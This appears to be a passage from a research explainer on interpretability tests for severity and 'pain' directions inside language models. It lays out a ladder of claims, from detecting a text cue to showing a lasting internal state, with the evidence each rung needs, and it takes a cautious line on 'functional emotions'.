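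The same study qualifies the earlier finding that the pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to the user's suffering. Ferrara presented the same insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. Harm to the assistant scored highest in some early and middle layers, but from the middle of each network onward, harm to one of the other two scored higher in most layers. A researcher checking whose danger a direction tracks should therefore use the layer where the severity test will read it.

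### A ladder of claims

The tests support claims of different strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The score detects a text cue | A reliable difference between dangerous and safe messages | Shuffled labels or random directions do as well |
| The score distinguishes situations | A difference that survives matched texts, crossed tone and a fixed reply | A word-based classifier does equally well on the same texts |
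| The score grades severity | A rise over several levels of harm in many templates, and a fall where a larger number is safer | One jump between two levels, or an equal rise for harmless quantities |
| The model uses severity | Natural-sized changes along the direction alter replies as predicted, more than random ones do | An effect only at extreme strengths, or the same answer whatever the question |
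| The model keeps a lasting state | An effect on later, unrelated turns that doesn't depend on looking back at the message | The effect disappears when later tokens can't draw on the earlier ones |

A later claim can hold even if an earlier one doesn't. A model could use a yes/no signal for danger without grading how serious the danger is, in which case the fourth claim would hold for danger but not for severity. It could equally have a graded severity score that doesn't affect its reply, though the score could still be useful to a monitor.

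The last claim is the hardest to support, because a model that mentions an overdose ten turns later may only have retrieved that information from the original message through attention. To test this, a researcher can block attention from later tokens to that message and check whether the difference in scores remains. The model's own replies must be the same in both versions or be blocked as well, because a warning in an earlier reply would also carry the information forward.

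Sofroniew and colleagues make no such claim for emotions. They found no convincing evidence of a constant emotional signal, including for the assistant's own state.

They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion, when these internal representations help produce it. They stress that this does not imply "any subjective experience of emotions". The same limit applies to severity, because every rung of the ladder concerns information and its effects on the model's output.
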